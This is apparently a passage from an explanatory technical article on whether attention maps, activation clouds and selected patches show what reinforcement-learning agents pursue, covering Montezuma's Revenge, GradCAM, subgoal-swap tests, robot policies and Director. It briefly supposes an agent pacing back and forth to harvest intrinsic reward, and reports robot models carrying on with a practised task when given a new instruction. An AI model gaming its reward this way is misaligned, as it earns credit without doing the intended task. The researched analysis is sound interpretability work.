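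The first method hides the strongest response in the map, the second covers inactive areas in haze, and the third makes opposite responses look alike. Only the last preserves both the size and sign of each response, provided the colour scale extends equally far on either side of zero, as in Matplotlib's example. Negative values can be worth seeing, since in at least one maze-playing agent they mark places the agent has yet to visit.

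### A bright cloud need not earn any reward

The feature-control agent's reward depends on how much the map's mean activation changes between two frames, as a share of the change in all 32 means. The cloud shows activations in only one frame, so even a perfectly drawn cloud does not show this change.

The agent gets no reward for a bright cloud that stays the same from one step to the next, or for a bright spot that moves without changing the map's mean. If the map's mean rises from 0 to 0.01 and no other map's mean changes, the agent gets the full reward of 0.05, even though the cloud might be too faint to see.

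Rescaling each frame by its own maximum can hide the change that the agent is rewarded for. If every activation in the map doubles, the mean doubles and the reward may be large, but the two clouds look identical. Hiding negative values can have a similar effect. If a group of cells goes from −0.5 to 0, the mean rises, but a viewer sees nothing there in either frame.

The reward also depends on the other 31 maps, which the overlay leaves out, so the same two clouds could accompany very different rewards.

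In the third sequence, the map can encourage the explorer towards the key only if his progress changes the map's mean. If the path consists of three active cells and each goes dark as he reaches it, the mean falls in steps and he can earn reward along the way. But if the map responds to open floor in front of him, the active area moves ahead of him, its mean stays about the same, and walking towards the key earns no intrinsic reward. The two cases can look much the same in a few screenshots.

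Even in the first case, the reward does not favour moving towards the key. It counts rises in the mean as well as falls, so if the cells lit up again when the explorer turned back, he could get as much reward by pacing up and down. Something else, such as the points for the key, would have to explain why he kept going.

In the fourth sequence, the appearance of the cloud probably changes the mean, so the agent would be rewarded at that step. But that step adds at most a sixtieth as much to the sub-controller's total as a scoring event such as taking the key. If the cloud then stayed constant, the agent would get no further intrinsic reward. The picture is consistent with a map that registers that the explorer has taken the sword. It is much weaker evidence that the agent was trying to produce that activation before the cloud appeared.

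A better picture of the reward would show the difference between two successive maps, with one colour for increases, another for decreases, and the same scale throughout the sequence. It would also need to show the change in each of the 32 means alongside, because increases and decreases in different parts of a map can cancel out.

### The attention maps behind the method

Dilokthanakul and colleagues took their drawing method from *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), a paper about a network trained to write captions for photographs. The pictures in the two papers look alike, but the numbers used to draw them have different functions in the two networks.

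The captioning network starts with a 14-by-14 grid of features, with 512 numbers at each of its 196 locations. Before each word, it computes a score *e*<sub>i</sub> for every location *i* and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{196}\exp(e_k)}$$

It then multiplies the features **a**<sub>i</sub> at each location by that location's weight and adds up the results:

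$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = \sum_{i=1}^{196}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

The network uses this sum, along with the previous word and its memory of the caption so far, to choose the next word. Xu and colleagues drew the weights *α*<sub>i</sub> as a picture. A location with zero weight adds nothing to the sum, so a dark area in the picture corresponds to features that the network left out at that step.

The cloud in Montezuma's Revenge consists of the activations in one feature map, but the agent's network passes all 32 maps to its next layer regardless of which one the meta-controller picked. That layer has a separate weight for every cell of every map, so a bright cell has almost no effect on the next action if its weight is near zero, and a dim cell in one of the other 31 maps might have a large effect.

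The caption maps also avoid some of the drawing problems. Their weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The network shrinks a 224-by-224 image by a factor of 16 to get its grid, so enlarging the weights by 16 makes them fit the full image without the uneven stretch described above. Xu and colleagues then smoothed the enlarged map with a Gaussian filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours.

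They found that the maps corresponded closely to human intuition. The maps were also useful when the captions were wrong. When one caption mistakenly described a woman holding a clock, a viewer could see which part of the photograph had the most weight at the word "clock" and guess why the network had made the mistake.

But even these maps are an incomplete record of what the network used. Xu and colleagues note that the receptive fields at the 196 locations overlap heavily, so the features at one location contain information about its surroundings. The network also sets its initial memory from the average of the features at all locations, so information from a dark area may have entered before the first word. At each step, the network also computes a number that scales the whole weighted sum. If this number is close to zero, hardly any information from the image passes on, yet the weights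 still add up to 1 and the map looks the same.

Training also affects the maps. Xu and colleagues added a penalty that encourages the network to give every location about the same total weight over a caption, so a bright area may partly reflect the penalty rather than the area's usefulness for a particular word.

### Maps that mark what a network cannot use

Class activation maps are meant to account for how the rest of a network uses its features. They are a standard way of explaining image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to a category such as "zebra". A class activation map adds up all the feature maps in a late layer, giving more weight to those that matter more for the category, and enlarges the result to cover the image. Researchers have also applied the best-known version, GradCAM, to agents that play Atari games.

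GradCAM multiplies each feature map by the average of the gradients over all its cells. Each gradient measures how much the category's score would change if the activation in that cell changed slightly. Using one weight for the whole map is a weakness because a network may use different parts of the map differently.

GradCAM can make a cell that the network ignores look brighter than one it uses. Suppose a map has only two cells. The upper cell has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.4. The lower cell has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0, because the network ignores it. GradCAM multiplies each activation by the average gradient, 0.2, so the upper cell gets a value of 0.2 and the lower one gets 0.6, three times as bright.

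Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether this happens in a realistic classifier. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and permanently cut the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not affect the output. The network still classified images reasonably well. The correct category was among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

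They then made two sets of 100 images. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the part the network could not use. For one set they joined two photographs, and for the other they used an image generator to stack one animal on top of another. For each explanation map, they divided the magnitude (the square root of the sum of the squared values) in the unusable part by the magnitude over the whole image. A correct map would score 0. A map with the same brightness everywhere would score about 0.49, the square root of the unusable part's 24% share of the image.

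GradCAM scored 22.7 on the joined photographs and 21.6 on the generated images. Of the eight methods tested, seven marked the unusable area to some extent. ScoreCAM had the lowest scores among those seven, 19.9 and 18.5. EigenCAM scored 51.7 and 55.8, so it emphasized the unusable area at least as much as a uniform map would have.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analysed a simple network with random weights whose output ignores the lower half of its feature maps. They proved that if the network has more than 20 filters, GradCAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not black. The proof covers only the start of training and a single layer after the convolution, but the experiments suggest that the problem persists in trained networks. GradCAM had passed earlier randomisation checks of whether an explanation depends on the network and the data at all, but passing them evidently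 doesn't guarantee that the bright areas are in the right place.

Only HiResCAM scored 0. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of an average, so in the two-cell example it would give 0.4 and 0. But enlarging the map causes an error in the other direction. HiResCAM left the bottom 61% of the image blank, even though the network could use all but the bottom 24%. The pixels in between still affected the output because they lay within the receptive fields of cells further up. A blank area in an enlarged map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored that part of the image.

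These experiments used classifiers, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues created the unusable area deliberately, so the results do not show how large the errors are in a game-playing agent. The cloud in Montezuma's Revenge is in one way cruder than a class activation map, because it does not estimate how the rest of the network uses the chosen map. But the feature-control reward counts every cell in the map equally, including any that the policy ignores. If a map responds to an enemy that does not affect the agent's choice of action, the bright spot over that enemy is misleading as a picture of what guides the agent, but changes in that spot still count towards the reward.

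## Whether the drawn choice governs the behaviour

A square drawn on the frame doesn't show whether the explorer would have gone elsewhere if the meta-controller had picked a different patch. Dilokthanakul and colleagues ran several experiments relevant to this question, and the last one led them to change their explanation of why the agent did well.

### Varying the weight of the subgoal

The first experiment varied β, the weight of the game's own reward in the sub-controller's total reward. It tested values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with both the pixel-control and the feature-control agent, on the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge, Frostbite, Q*bert and Private Eye. The researchers trained each version four times and compared its average score with that of a baseline A3C agent without a meta-controller.

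With β at 1, the agent got no intrinsic reward for reaching its subgoal and scored about the same as the baseline. It still had the meta-controller, the extra memory layer and the code for the current subgoal, so none of these raised the score without the intrinsic reward. Dilokthanakul and colleagues therefore attribute any significant gain or loss at other values of β to that reward.

With β at 0, the sub-controller is rewarded only for following its subgoal, and the agents did very poorly. The sub-controller can follow only a few dozen subgoals, which limits what it can learn to do. Even with β at 0.25, the agents did worse than the baseline in Q*bert, where points are frequent.

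The best value was 0.75 in all four games. With that setting, the feature-control agent beat the others in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite and was competitive in Q*bert and Private Eye. Four runs per setting is not many for agents whose scores can collapse during training, but the agreement across games makes luck less likely to explain the result.

So the agent did better with intrinsic reward. But whenever it earned that reward, the meta-controller was also choosing what the reward was for. The gain could have come from the reward, the choice, or both.

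A comparison with two other hierarchical agents did not settle this. They were FuN, introduced in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), and Option-Critic, which learns several lower-level behaviours and a rule for choosing among them. In Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Zaxxon, the feature-control agent's best scores were higher than Option-Critic's but lower than FuN's. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached about the same best score as FuN with less than a fifth as many observations. The researchers warn that the scores are not directly comparable, because their games skipped frames at random and those used for the other two agents did not.

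At that point, they argued that part of the gain came from better exploration. The meta-controller could send the agent to one part of the screen after another, which covers more ground than trying single actions at random. As support, they cited how the pixel-control agent visibly moved towards the chosen patch.

### The same reward without a meta-controller

In an update dated 22 November 2017, Dilokthanakul and colleagues reported the missing comparison with a flat agent, which has no meta-controller, trained on the same kind of mixture of game reward and feature-control reward. The flat agent did as well as the hierarchical agent in Montezuma's Revenge. They concluded that the meta-controller's decisions "do not significantly contribute" to the feature-control agent's success, and that the advantage came more from learning useful features than from exploring with reusable skills.

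The short update gives no learning curves or number of runs, and it does not specify which feature map the flat agent earned reward for changing. The agent is unlikely to have been rewarded for all 32 equally, because their shares always add up to 1 and it would have earned the same 0.05 at every step where any map's mean changed.

Later publications kept the new explanation. In the abstract of the 2019 journal version, Dilokthanakul and colleagues call the intrinsic reward crucial and write that most of the benefit seems to come from the representations learned during training. They still describe exploration through the meta-controller as one of the method's aims. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards better data efficiency in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), Dilokthanakul also credits the extra training signals from the intrinsic rewards.

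An agent with no meta-controller to pick a map, and so no clouds to draw, reached the same score as the agent that had one. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the clouds as the reason the second agent succeeded. But the comparison covered only one game and only feature control, so it doesn't show whether the pixel-control agent needed its squares.

The score also doesn't show whether the choice steered the explorer from moment to moment. If one agent sends the explorer straight to the key and another first has him jump around in a chosen corner for 60 steps, both get the same score once they have the key, even though the subgoal controlled a good deal of what the second agent did. There is some reason to expect such an influence, because most steps in Montezuma's Revenge bring no points, and on those steps the sub-controller gets more reward if it uses the code.

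### A choice can steer without being needed

Experiments with simulated robots show more clearly why usefulness and control are different. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied four tasks in which a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. In their best hierarchical agent, HIRO, the upper level sets a target position every 10 steps, and the lower level earns reward only for getting closer to it. Single-level agents made almost no progress on these tasks.

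The researchers first tested whether the hierarchy made learning easier. They trained a single-level "shadow" agent on experience that was 70% its own and 30% the hierarchical agent's. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided it learned from rewards summed over three steps. Apparently, it had mainly lacked good experience.

Nachum and colleagues then looked for simpler ways to get that experience. Explore & Exploit trains two single-level policies, one to maximise the task's reward and one to reach randomly chosen targets. Every so often, the program randomly picks one to control the robot, choosing the target-reaching policy 20% of the time. Switching Ensemble trains five policies to maximise the task's reward and switches between them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. They conclude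 that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from better exploration.

Neither method has a learned upper level that picks subgoals, so the upper level was largely replaceable. But HIRO's lower level earned reward only for approaching its target, so the target very likely determined where the robot went. The flat agent's result in Montezuma's Revenge is therefore compatible with both a meta-controller that steered the explorer a great deal and one that had no effect on him.

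The two teams disagree about where the benefit comes from. Dilokthanakul and colleagues credit learned features and play down exploration. The disagreement may be because the teams studied different problems. Nachum and colleagues used coordinates as goals to keep the difficulty of learning a good goal representation out of the comparison. They also caution that other tasks and other kinds of hierarchy might give different results.

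### Swapping the subgoal

To test whether the drawn choice governs the behaviour, a researcher could change the subgoal, for instance in the pixel-control agent, while keeping everything else the same. Dilokthanakul and colleagues did not report such a test, although they suggested measuring how far their agents had learned to control the environment.

1. Stop the game when the meta-controller is about to make a new pick. Save the state of the game, the network's weights, its memory, and its previous action and reward.
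2. Restart from that point with the code for one patch, and hold the code fixed for 100 steps.
3. Restart from the same point with the code for another patch.
4. Repeat both many times, because the agent chooses its actions at random from its policy's probabilities.
5. Compare where the explorer goes, and do the same from many other starting points.

A suitable measure is *S*<sub>k</sub>, patch *k*'s average share of the change on the screen during those 100 steps. The effect of picking patch *k* instead of patch *j* in situation *x* is then

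$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[S_k \mid x, g=k] - \mathbb{E}[S_k \mid x, g=j]$$

where *g* is the subgoal that the researcher sets. Suppose patch 17 covers the ladder and accounts for 60% of the change when the code is 17. If its share drops to 10% under the code for a far corner, the code matters a great deal. If it drops only to 55%, the explorer was going to the ladder anyway.

Even a large effect would not prove that the sub-controller treats the code as a place. Code 17 might only trigger a habit of walking right. A researcher could check this by starting the explorer to the right of the patch, where the habit would take him further away. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), a paper on robots that follow written instructions, describes a similar problem in which an instruction selects a familiar trajectory.

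The choice of codes also matters, because the sub-controller has had no practice with a patch in rooms where the meta-controller never picks it. Odd behaviour there would reveal little about normal play. For the feature-control agent, the measure would have to be the selected map's share of the change in the 32 means.

*Do-JEPA* (2026) describes a good template for testing whether the drawn choice governs the behaviour. The method saves the full state of a simulator, including its random-number generator, and runs it twice from that state with only one difference. Replaying a run reproduces it exactly, so any divergence between the two runs must come from that difference. The experiment replaces a single action with doing nothing, but the same procedure would work for a subgoal.

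#### Reaching a subgoal is a different measure

Much research on hierarchical agents instead measures how often the lower level reaches its subgoal. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) calls a subgoal (1 − ε) controllable if the policy for that subgoal achieves it with probability at least 1 − ε within the time allowed. If ε is 0.05 and the explorer climbs the ladder on 95% of attempts whatever the code is, the ladder meets this definition even though the code has no influence. A code could also reliably make him move towards a ledge he never reaches, so that it affects his behaviour although the ledge fails the definition.

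A bad outcome, such as a missed subgoal, may be due to a poor goal from the upper level or to poor execution by the lower one (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a common training method makes this problem worse. When the lower level stops short of a subgoal, the method relabels the places it did visit as the intended subgoals. The upper level then keeps picking subgoals that the lower level cannot reach.

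To fix this, they give the upper level credit for a subgoal only if the agent ends up within a set distance of it. If the agent fails, the program records a return of zero for that subgoal and separately credits the last waypoint the agent reached. By contrast, the 2017 meta-controller learns only from the score, so nothing discourages it from picking patches that the explorer ignores.

### Robots that carry on with the old task

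Researchers have recently run a version of the swap test on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The instruction is analogous to the subgoal, and in some systems it is one. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), for example, a higher-level policy issues commands to such a model.

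Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave three such models different but feasible instructions in simulated scenes with layouts the models knew from training. They used 50 new tasks, some with unfamiliar objects, and recorded whether the gripper touched the object in the new instruction or the object from the task the model had practised in that scene. They also ran the models on the original tasks without the instruction. The table gives average percentages.

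| Model | Success on original tasks | Same tasks, no instruction | New instruction: touched the right object | New instruction: touched the old task's object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 63.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 |

All three models mostly carried on with the old task. Someone who watched OpenVLA-OFT complete 97.1% of its original tasks, with the instruction printed under each video, would naturally have thought it was following the instructions.

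π0 is the most interesting case here. Its success rate collapsed without an instruction, so it seemed to need one. But when the instruction changed, it still touched the old object more than twice as often as the right one. Perhaps an empty instruction was simply an unfamiliar input that disrupted its behaviour. In any case, removing a command and changing it are different tests, and a researcher who ran only the first could have badly overestimated the model's obedience.

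The old object was part of the problem. When Fang and colleagues removed it from one set of scenes and kept the same instructions, the models touched the right object 64.4% of the time on average, up from 39.0%. This suggests that the models could often follow the new instruction but that the familiar object influenced them more, much as a nearby key can influence an agent more than the chosen patch in Montezuma's Revenge.

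*LangForce* (2026) reports a result closer to the flat agent's. A robot model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the images were usually enough to indicate the task. As with the flat agent, the score hardly depended on the command, and only swapping the instructions could show whether the model trained with them obeyed them.

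Fang and colleagues also strengthened the instruction's effect by computing one action with it and one without it at each step, then exaggerating the difference. When a separately trained policy supplied the action without an instruction, this raised π0.5's rate of touching the right object from 30.8% to 46.3%. The difference between the two actions also roughly measures how much the instruction affects the movement at that moment. For a game-playing agent, a researcher could compare the action probabilities under two subgoal codes and print the result beside the frame.

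### Subgoals that decode into images

The case for reading subgoals as motives is stronger when the sub-controller receives no reward from the game. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) built such an agent, called Director, in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. It learns a world model, a network that condenses what the agent has seen into *s*, a summary of the current situation in 1,024 numbers, and predicts how *s* will change. Every eight steps, the meta-controller makes eight choices with eight options each, so there are almost 17 million possible combinations. Another network turns the chosen combination into a goal *g*, which has the same format as *s*.

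The sub-controller then earns reward for making the situation resemble the goal:

$$r_t = \frac{g \cdot s_{t+1}}{\max(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert s_{t+1}\rVert)^2}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the larger of the two lists' geometric lengths, squared. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 only when the two lists are identical. The world model has learned to reconstruct frames from its summaries, so it can also turn a goal into an image, which a researcher can place beside the actual frame.

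This set-up corresponds to β = 0. The 2017 agents did very poorly at that setting, but Director learned to perform well in a wide range of games and simulated robot tasks. Because the sub-controller received none of the game's reward, that reward could influence its actions only through the goals it learned to reach. Hafner and colleagues note that earlier hierarchies had needed to give the lower level the task's reward, "calling into question the benefit of their high-level controller". They include FuN in this criticism and consider its advantage over a single-level agent limited. Vezhnevets and colleagues, however, reported that FuN dramatically outperformed a strong baseline on tasks requiring long-term memory or planning.

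They also trained a version whose sub-controller also received the task reward, weighted half as much as the goal reward. This version closed the remaining performance gap with DreamerV2, a leading single-level agent. But its goal images are weaker evidence of what it is pursuing, because the sub-controller could once again earn reward while ignoring them.

The images from the standard version are often easy to interpret. In Crafter, a survival game, they show more wood and stone in the inventory, and a cave or small island to hide in as night falls. Like the image crops that Bagaria and colleagues stored, they specify an outcome, but they can also show things the agent is not pursuing. In a task with balloons to collect, for example, the sub-controller reached the balloons in the goal images even though the wall textures did not match. A still image also leaves out speed, which Hafner and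 colleagues think is probably part of the goals for walking robots.

The experiments varied the type of goal, the goal reward and the exploration bonus, but did not give the sub-controller different goals from the same starting point. This test would be especially informative in Pong, where the goal image shows a higher score and the agent then outplays its opponent. If the meta-controller nearly always picks a higher score, the sub-controller could learn to win without using the goal. Giving it a goal with a lower score from the same position would be an easy way to check this.

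## Agents that see only the patches they select

The agents described so far choose each action with a network that receives the whole frame, so they can respond to things outside the square or cloud on the picture. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built an agent that chooses its actions using only the positions of ten small patches of the frame. The agent looks at the patches it selects without changing them, and it earns no reward for selecting them.

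### From 529 patches to ten positions

The program shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and moves a 7-by-7 window across it, four pixels at a time. The window fits in 23 positions in each direction, which gives 529 overlapping patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 147 numbers.

Two small learned matrices turn each patch into two lists of four numbers, its key and its query. The program then compares the key of every patch *i* with the query of every patch *j*:

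$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{q}_j/\sqrt{147})}{\sum_{m=1}^{529}\exp(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{q}_m/\sqrt{147})}$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Dividing by √147 keeps the results from becoming too large. The fraction turns the results for patch *i* into shares that add up to 1, which Tang and colleagues describe as a vote. Each patch divides one vote among all the patches, including itself, and *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the share that patch *i* gives to patch *j*. The importance of patch *j* is the sum of the shares it receives.

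Suppose a frame from a racing game has only three patches: a marker at a bend, a piece of road edge and some plain grass. The three comparisons for the marker's key come to 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the marker's vote splits into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table adds made-up votes from the other two patches.

| Vote from | To the bend marker | To the road edge | To the grass |
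|---|---|---|---|
| Bend marker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Road edge | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the agent could keep only one patch, it would keep the bend marker. The real agent keeps the ten patches with the highest totals. It scales the row and column of each patch's centre to lie between 0 and 1, and discards the patch's contents. It then passes the resulting 20 numbers to the controller, a network of 16 units with a memory of earlier steps.

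The agent has only 3,667 adjustable parameters. Picking the top ten patches is an all-or-nothing step, which makes the usual training by gradients difficult, so Tang and colleagues instead used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries many versions of the parameters and moves its search towards those that score best.

Surprisingly, positions are enough to play a game. A position also carries some information about what is there, because the selection step and the controller evolved together, so the controller could come to rely on the selection step picking the same kinds of things every time. When Tang and colleagues sorted the patches from 20 test episodes by importance, the most important ones showed the red and white markers at bends in the racing game and fireballs in a shooting game. Patches with almost no importance were mostly featureless.

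### How complete the picture is

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this kind of attention as a bottleneck on the input, before any encoding layer. At that stage, no layer has mixed information from different parts of the frame. The ten patches cover at most 490 of the 9,216 pixels, and the contents of the rest cannot reach the controller. This is an advantage over the cloud in Montezuma's Revenge, which shows only one of the 32 feature maps the network uses.

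Even so, one frame with ten squares on it doesn't show everything the action depends on. The controller has a memory, so a viewer would need all the frames since the start of the episode. The program also sorts the patches by importance, so the order of their positions in the list may affect the action. Tang and colleagues draw more important patches in a more opaque white, which shows at least some of that order.

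The discarded patches also affect which patches are selected, because every patch contributes to the scores used for selection. In a frame that is mostly grass, most of those contributions come from grass. A change to the background could therefore change which patches are selected, even if the road looked exactly the same.

The picture also shows more than the controller receives. A viewer sees a fireball inside a white square, but the controller gets only two coordinates for that square.

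### Scores in the original and altered games

Tang and colleagues tested the agent in two games. In CarRacing, the player sees a car from above and drives it around a random track. Visiting every track tile earns 1,000 points in total, and each step subtracts 0.1. In DoomTakeCover, the player sees a room in first person and moves left or right to avoid monsters' fireballs. The player earns one point for each step survived, up to 2,100.

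Over 100 episodes of each game, the agent averaged 914 in CarRacing, which counts as solved above 900, and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, which counts as solved above 750. An earlier agent with about 4.7 million parameters had scored 906 in CarRacing and 1,092 in DoomTakeCover.

They then changed how the games looked without retraining the agent. For comparison, they ran the earlier agent, which, like Director, uses a world model. In CarRacing, they also tested an agent whose whole network had evolved together (the genetic algorithm in the table) and one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

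| Version of the game | Patch agent | World model | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Different colours | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob in the background | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 | 959 | – | – |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | – | – |
| Different floor | 1,120 | 218 | – | – |
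| Floating text | 1,035 | 240 | – | – |

The patch agent's score dropped little in most versions. Its drop with higher walls is probably real, since the standard error of each Doom average is about 60 points or less. The world model did much worse. Tang and colleagues think this is because its summary of a frame has to include whatever is needed to redraw the frame, relevant or not. An unfamiliar floor can therefore corrupt the summary, while the patch agent can leave the floor out.

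These results support the claim that the agent ignores much of the scenery, but they are weaker evidence about what it does respond to. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes suited attention-based agents and did not alter the objects of interest.

### Squares on a portrait, a fake lane and noise

In DoomTakeCover, some of the squares fall on the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait of the player. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these fixed points to estimate its distance from the fireballs.

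That is possible, but the portrait never moves, so the controller could store its coordinates as constants in its weights. Another explanation is that the agent has to select ten patches even when fewer are useful, and the portrait fills the spare places. The controller might then use the portrait's presence or absence in the top ten to estimate how much else is on the screen. Under either explanation, the portrait has no value of its own, although someone looking at the picture might think the agent was checking its health.

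A more serious problem arose when Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one in CarRacing and changed the blue value of the fake lane's colour. The squares moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. In the original game, most squares lie along the edge of the road and move to the bends before the car turns, so the agent seems to be trying to stay on the track.

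The picture was still an accurate record of the selected patches. Labelling them "the track" would be a mistake, because the agent had only learned to select a visual pattern that had always marked the track in training. Similarly, the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level because the coin had always been there in training. The experiment doesn't separate colour from shape, so the patch-selecting agent may even have selected the fake lane for its colour.

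When Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with a video of a cat, the agent selected patches on the cat and the car stopped. The controller received only the positions of the ten selected patches, not the images in them, and those positions no longer followed a road.

#### Driving by the gaps

When the background was random noise, the agent trained on the original game selected only noise and scored −58. Agents trained from scratch on the noisy background also selected only noise, but they still learned to drive. With ten patches, their average score was 577.

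In the interactive version of the paper, Tang and colleagues explain that the controller apparently learned to avoid the selected locations. Tang and Ha (2020) add in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the controller seems to estimate where the lane is from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen.

The controller could steer towards the side of the screen with fewer squares. Suppose the road covers a quarter of the left half and none of the right half, and the squares are spread evenly over the noise. The left half then has three-quarters as much noise as the right, so on average 4.3 of the ten squares fall on the left and 5.7 on the right. Random variation would often obscure this difference in a single frame, but the controller can use its memory to combine several frames.

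More patches would make the difference easier to detect, which fits the scores. Agents with five patches scored 452 on average, and those with 20 scored 660.

So the squares can be a complete record of what enters the controller at each step and still leave out the road, which matters most. Someone who took them as a picture of what the agent was trying to reach would be wrong, since the agent was driving away from what they marked.

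The gap explanation is still a guess from watching the agent drive. But this agent is unusually easy to test, because its controller takes only 20 numbers. A researcher could feed the controller made-up positions, with more on the right than on the left, and check whether the agent steers left.

### An agent that ignored the fireballs

Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, give a reason to doubt that the agent in the Doom pictures tracks the fireballs under its squares in order to dodge them. Their own agent groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions and describes each region by 11 numbers, such as its colour, size and position. A typical frame has 11 to 13 regions, and the agent selects among them. In the simplest version, which has 1,406 parameters, the controller receives only the centre of a single region.

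Pinto and Tavares also retrained the patch agent with the same, smaller training budget. In CarRacing, the one-region agent scored 910 and the patch agent 889. In DoomTakeCover, the one-region agent scored 931 and the patch agent 959, a difference small enough to be chance.

The one-region agent in DoomTakeCover had no information about fireballs, because they disappeared when it simplified the colours. It selected the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the player's current position, so a player who keeps moving is usually somewhere else when the fireball arrives.

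Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch agent might also be relying on regular movement and ignoring the fireballs' coordinates. Equal scores alone can't establish this. A version of their own agent with ten regions and a somewhat larger network scored 1,193 and seemed to react more to fireballs. A researcher could test whether the patch agent uses the fireballs' coordinates by replacing them with random ones and seeing whether the player dies sooner.

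Their CarRacing agent selects the smaller area of grass, which is usually on the side the car has to turn towards. A viewer who sees that area highlighted could easily conclude that the agent wants to drive onto the grass.

### Soft attention

An agent can give each region of the frame a weight instead of discarding most of the frame. This is called soft attention, and ordinary gradient-based training works with it because small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained soft-attention agents on 57 Atari games.

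Their network turns the frame into a 27-by-20 grid of features. It produces four queries from its memory of earlier steps, and each query assigns weights to the grid cells. As in the captioning network, the weights add up to 1 and the network receives the weighted sum of the features. The researchers can draw four attention maps for every frame, one for each query.

#### The cost in score

On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the attention agent's median score was 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for a network without attention. So attention did not reduce overall performance here, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

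The median doesn't show how widely the results varied between games. In Seaquest, the attention agent scored 546.5% and the other network 8.5%. Their scores were 12.3% and 5,885.2%, respectively, in Chopper Command, and 0.1% and 52.6% in Montezuma's Revenge.

Nikulin and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding an attention step to an established network. Their coarse version had a higher average score than the original network in five of six games and scored within 5% of it in the sixth, BeamRider. The scores varied widely, so this is better evidence that the attention step didn't hurt performance than that it improved it. Their sharper version did lower scores, for example in BeamRider.

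#### What the weights leave out

Dim areas in a soft attention map still have some weight, and many small weights could add up. Mott and colleagues tested this in four games by setting every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaling the rest. The scores stayed broadly similar, so the agents were mostly using the bright areas.

But each bright cell can contain information from elsewhere. The layers that produce the grid include a memory that combines each cell with its neighbours at every step, so information can spread across the grid over time. Mott and colleagues accept that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

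They also tested whether the agent acts on what it attends to. In Seaquest, they pasted a fish into the frames at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent shifted its attention to the fish, approached it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent was responding to the fish rather than replaying a memorised routine.

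The agent can also attend to a place where there is nothing yet. In Breakout, a game in which the player hits a ball with a paddle, the agent attends to a point along the ball's path and moves towards the ball once it crosses that point. Mott and colleagues call such points trip wires. A bright trip wire marks a place where an event would change the agent's action, even though the agent doesn't need to go there.

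#### Agreement with human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues compared their maps with eye-tracking records of people playing the same games. One of their measures rescales each map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. An average of 0 means the map matches people's gaze no better than chance.

The coarse version scored between 0.51 and 1.66 in five games. The sharper version ranged from 1.39 in Breakout to −0.23 in Space Invaders. It also scored below zero, which is worse than random, in Ms. Pac-Man, so Nikulin and colleagues are too generous when they conclude that all the models did better than random. They are right that none was a clear winner.

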